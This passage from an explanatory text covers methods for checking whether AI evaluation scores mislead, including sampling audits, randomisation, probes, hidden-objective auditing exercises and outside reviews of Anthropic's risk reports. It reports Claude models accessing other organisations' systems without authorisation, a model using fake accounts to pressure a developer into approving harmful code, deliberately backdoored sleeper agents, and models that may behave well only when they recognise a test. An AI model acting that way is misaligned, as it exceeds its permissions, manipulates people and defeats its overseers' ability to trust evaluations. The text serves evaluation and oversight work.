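70% ± 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 70% ± 9 points, or about 61 to 79%

If 90% of the work were correct, a random sample of 100 cases would contain 70 or fewer correct ones less than once in a million. So fully checking 100 cases is enough to show that approval overstates quality by roughly 20 points.

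The developer can also look up what the routine reviewers decided in the same 100 cases. Suppose they approved 66 of the 70 correct ones and 24 of the 30 wrong ones. The wrong approvals raise the approval rate 24 points above the true rate of correct cases, and the 4 correct cases they didn't approve lower it by 4, which accounts for the difference of 20 points. The 24 wrong approvals are probably the most useful part of the audit, because they show which faults the reviewers miss.

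This measures the gap between the score and the true value, but not the regret, which depends on what else the developer could have chosen. Suppose an older version of the agent had an approval rate of 80%, and experts find 75 of 100 of its cases, picked at random, correct. The older version now looks better, but with samples of this size a difference of 5 points could easily be chance. To detect a true difference of 5 points with 80% probability, the experts would have to check about 1,250 cases from each version, though giving both versions the same tasks may reduce this number. Showing that a score is inflated requires checking far fewer cases than showing that it led to the wrong choice.

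The main drawback of this check is the expert time it requires. Wen and colleagues describe judgments from experts without a time limit as too expensive for large-scale training or evaluation. The check also fails if the experts miss the same things as everyone else. Wen and colleagues point out that developers usually notice a bad model by looking at a few of its outputs, but outputs that mislead evaluators can mislead developers too. Having a second person review the same material in the same few minutes mostly shows whether people agree.

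A small sample is also likely to miss rare faults. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 cases, 100 random cases will miss it about 90% of the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests that were meant to be offline but had internet access because of a misconfiguration. Anthropic found three of the incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. If each incident took up one transcript, a random sample of 100 would have had about a 0.2% chance of including any of the three.

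That search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic discovered this, and then the fourth incident, while assembling records for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It then ran a simple scan of about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Searching is better than sampling for finding rare faults, but a search finds only what its filters match, and both methods miss any files left off the list to be checked.

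### Outcomes and random decisions

Real outcomes can sometimes replace an expert's judgment, as they did for the customers of the shopping assistant. Waiting for outcomes takes time, and people bear the consequences of bad decisions in the meantime. This check also fails when the outcome doesn't show how the alternative would have turned out, as with the $950 dishwasher and the decision to withdraw Hans's life support.

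Making some decisions at random reveals some of the missing outcomes. Suppose the bank picks 50 refused applicants with low scores at random and lends to them, and 20 repay. The estimated repayment rate among refused applicants with low scores is 40%, with a 95% interval of about 26% to 54%. Taking the 90% rate for approved applicants as given, the rate for everyone with a low score is between about 39% and 61%. That whole range is below the 75% at which lending becomes worthwhile, whereas the original records were consistent with any rate from 18% to 98%.

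Each of these loans loses 1.4 on average (0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 3), so the experiment costs about 70. If the bank trusted its model, it would lose 100 on every 100 such applicants. But the experiment also harms borrowers who default, and in other settings a similar experiment may be unacceptable. A court, for example, can't release dangerous defendants at random to complete its records. The experiment can also mislead if officers treat the random loans differently. It measures only the recorded outcome, not any other aims a decision may serve.

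When a system shapes its own data, the people responsible for it can randomise its use. In the radiotherapy example, the model could guide treatment for half of the patients while the other half receive the same care as before. Six-month survival would be 50% with the model and 60% without it, even though the AUC would suggest that the model was helping. About 385 patients in each half would be enough to detect this difference with 80% probability.

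Half the patients in such a trial get worse care, although nobody knows beforehand which half. The comparison becomes unreliable if doctors apply what they learned from the model to patients who are meant to be treated without it. Assigning whole hospitals instead of individual patients avoids this but usually requires many more patients. Randomisation does not correct a poor choice of measure, such as user clicks in OpenAI's A/B tests.

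### Training with more and less information

Developers can also vary what raters see, by training one copy of a system on ratings from people who saw only the final reports and another on ratings from people who also saw the logs. Experts with full access then compare the two. If the second copy does better work, the difference estimates how much the information gap lowered the quality of the first copy's work. Liang and colleagues did something similar with their two shopping assistants.

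The same approach works when a teacher has extra information. A developer can train one learner with a teacher that sees the solutions and another with a teacher that doesn't, then test both learners without solutions. Scoring each learner on agreement with its teacher would be unfair, because the two teachers behave differently.

In a simpler version that needs no training, the same raters score the same work before and after they see the logs. In the CUDA example, an evaluator with a suspicion of one half would rate hidden attempts above open ones before seeing the logs and below them afterwards. This reversal shows that training on the original ratings would favour the wrong behaviour. However, raters can score only what the current system does, and further training may produce new behaviour that misleads them in other ways.

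The full comparison requires an extra training run as well as the better ratings. Its result is hard to interpret if anything else changes at the same time, as happened when Chandna and colleagues restored the missing stories. If the two copies do equally well, the information gap may be unimportant, or the better-informed raters may still have lacked the fact that mattered.

### Tests on the model itself

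A system may contain information that its evaluators lack, so researchers have tried to detect faults with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues adapted a probe that had worked well on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared in the prompt.

The original probe compares the model's internal activity for two short texts in which an AI is asked whether it is helpful, answering "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The difference gives a direction, and the probe measures how far the activity for a program points in that direction. On the sleeper agent, it separated flawed from correct programs with an AUROC (another name for the AUC) of 99.3%. Wen and colleagues' version did little better than chance on a model that had gone through ordinary reinforcement learning.

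To give the probe its best chance, the researchers replaced the single direction with a small neural network, tried many settings and reported the best result. Choosing the best of many results should have inflated the score (the optimizer's curse), so the probe's failure is more convincing than a single bad score would be. The dispute over how they trained their models affects how typical the errors were, but not whether the probe detected them.

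One possible explanation is that the sleeper agent writes good programs without the trigger and bad ones with it, so the probe may have detected the trigger's effect rather than the flaws. A model that makes an ordinary mistake may have nothing inside it that marks the program as wrong, in which case no probe could find it. The results are also consistent with a probe that measured the wrong thing. Probes take little compute to run, but their false alarms can create a lot of work when faults are rare. If a probe flags 95% of faulty outputs and 2% of sound ones, and one output in 1,000 is faulty, there will be about 21 false alarms for every real one.

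Auditing exercises test people and tools on models whose hidden objective the organisers know. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it had learned that reward models favour, including absurd things such as adding chocolate to recipes. This objective is close to the distortion, because the model aims for a high score rather than good answers. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams with access to its internals and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

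The result shows how much access matters, though the exercise was easier than a real audit in one respect. The teams could find explicit descriptions of the reward models' flaws in invented documents included in the training data, but ordinary ratings contain no such descriptions.

*AuditBench* (2026) had an AI agent audit 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Tools that worked well alone often did not help the agent. It did best with tools that generated varied prompts for the model and did not examine its internals. Its success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models trained on examples of the behaviour were harder to audit than models trained on documents describing it. Since RLHF also works through examples, success on the easier models may be weak evidence that an audit would detect distortions from ordinary training. These exercises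 take considerable work to build, and the organisers can score them only because they know the answer.

Behavioural tests have a further weakness if the system can recognise them. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving harmful code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree on whether this was because training had improved or because the models recognised that they were being tested. A safer model and one that behaves well only when it recognises a test would produce the same test records but behave differently in use.

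Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that AI awareness of being evaluated may be more common than the company believes. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen proposed in 2024 that developers mix tests with real tasks without revealing which is which. Fudenberg and Liang explain that a developer can then, in theory, do as well as with an AI known to be aligned, if the AI has imperfect recall and the developer can run enough tests. The AI must also be unable to tell the tests from real work, and such tests are difficult to make.

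### What outside reviewers can see

Outside reviewers have no stake in a good result, but the developer usually decides what they see. In its August report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based their review on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the public version left out.

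Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The withheld examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could also have judged the risk to be low, but trusted the monitoring more. The difference matters because, if the risk is low only while capabilities are limited, it may rise as models improve.

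Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions during the company's check. But their review relied on the report alone, so they could assess Anthropic's account of its evidence better than the evidence itself. They were also not confident that their methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

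Additional evidence can also make a reviewer less worried. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report in which Anthropic claimed that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, which relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a no in its summary. METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. So a reader can't correct for missing evidence by assuming it is always unfavorable.

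In a later assessment, METR had much more access but could publish less of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the August report. The public version said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

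The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to 2 and how uncertain the company was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic may have had good reasons for the redactions, but they leave the public with its own information gap. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't compare METR's interpretation with the others. METR did keep the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know that there is a gap and roughly which conclusions it affects.

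### A check for each information gap

| Information gap | Score that misleads | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator sees too little | Approval rate, learned reward | Experts with full access check a random sample, including work from an alternative system |
| The teacher knows too much | Agreement with the teacher | Test the learner without the extra information, against a learner whose teacher also lacked it |
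| Records exist only for some cases | Accuracy on recorded cases | Approve some of the refused cases at random and record the outcomes |
| The system's own actions shape the data | Accuracy after deployment | Randomise where people use the system and compare outcomes with and without it |
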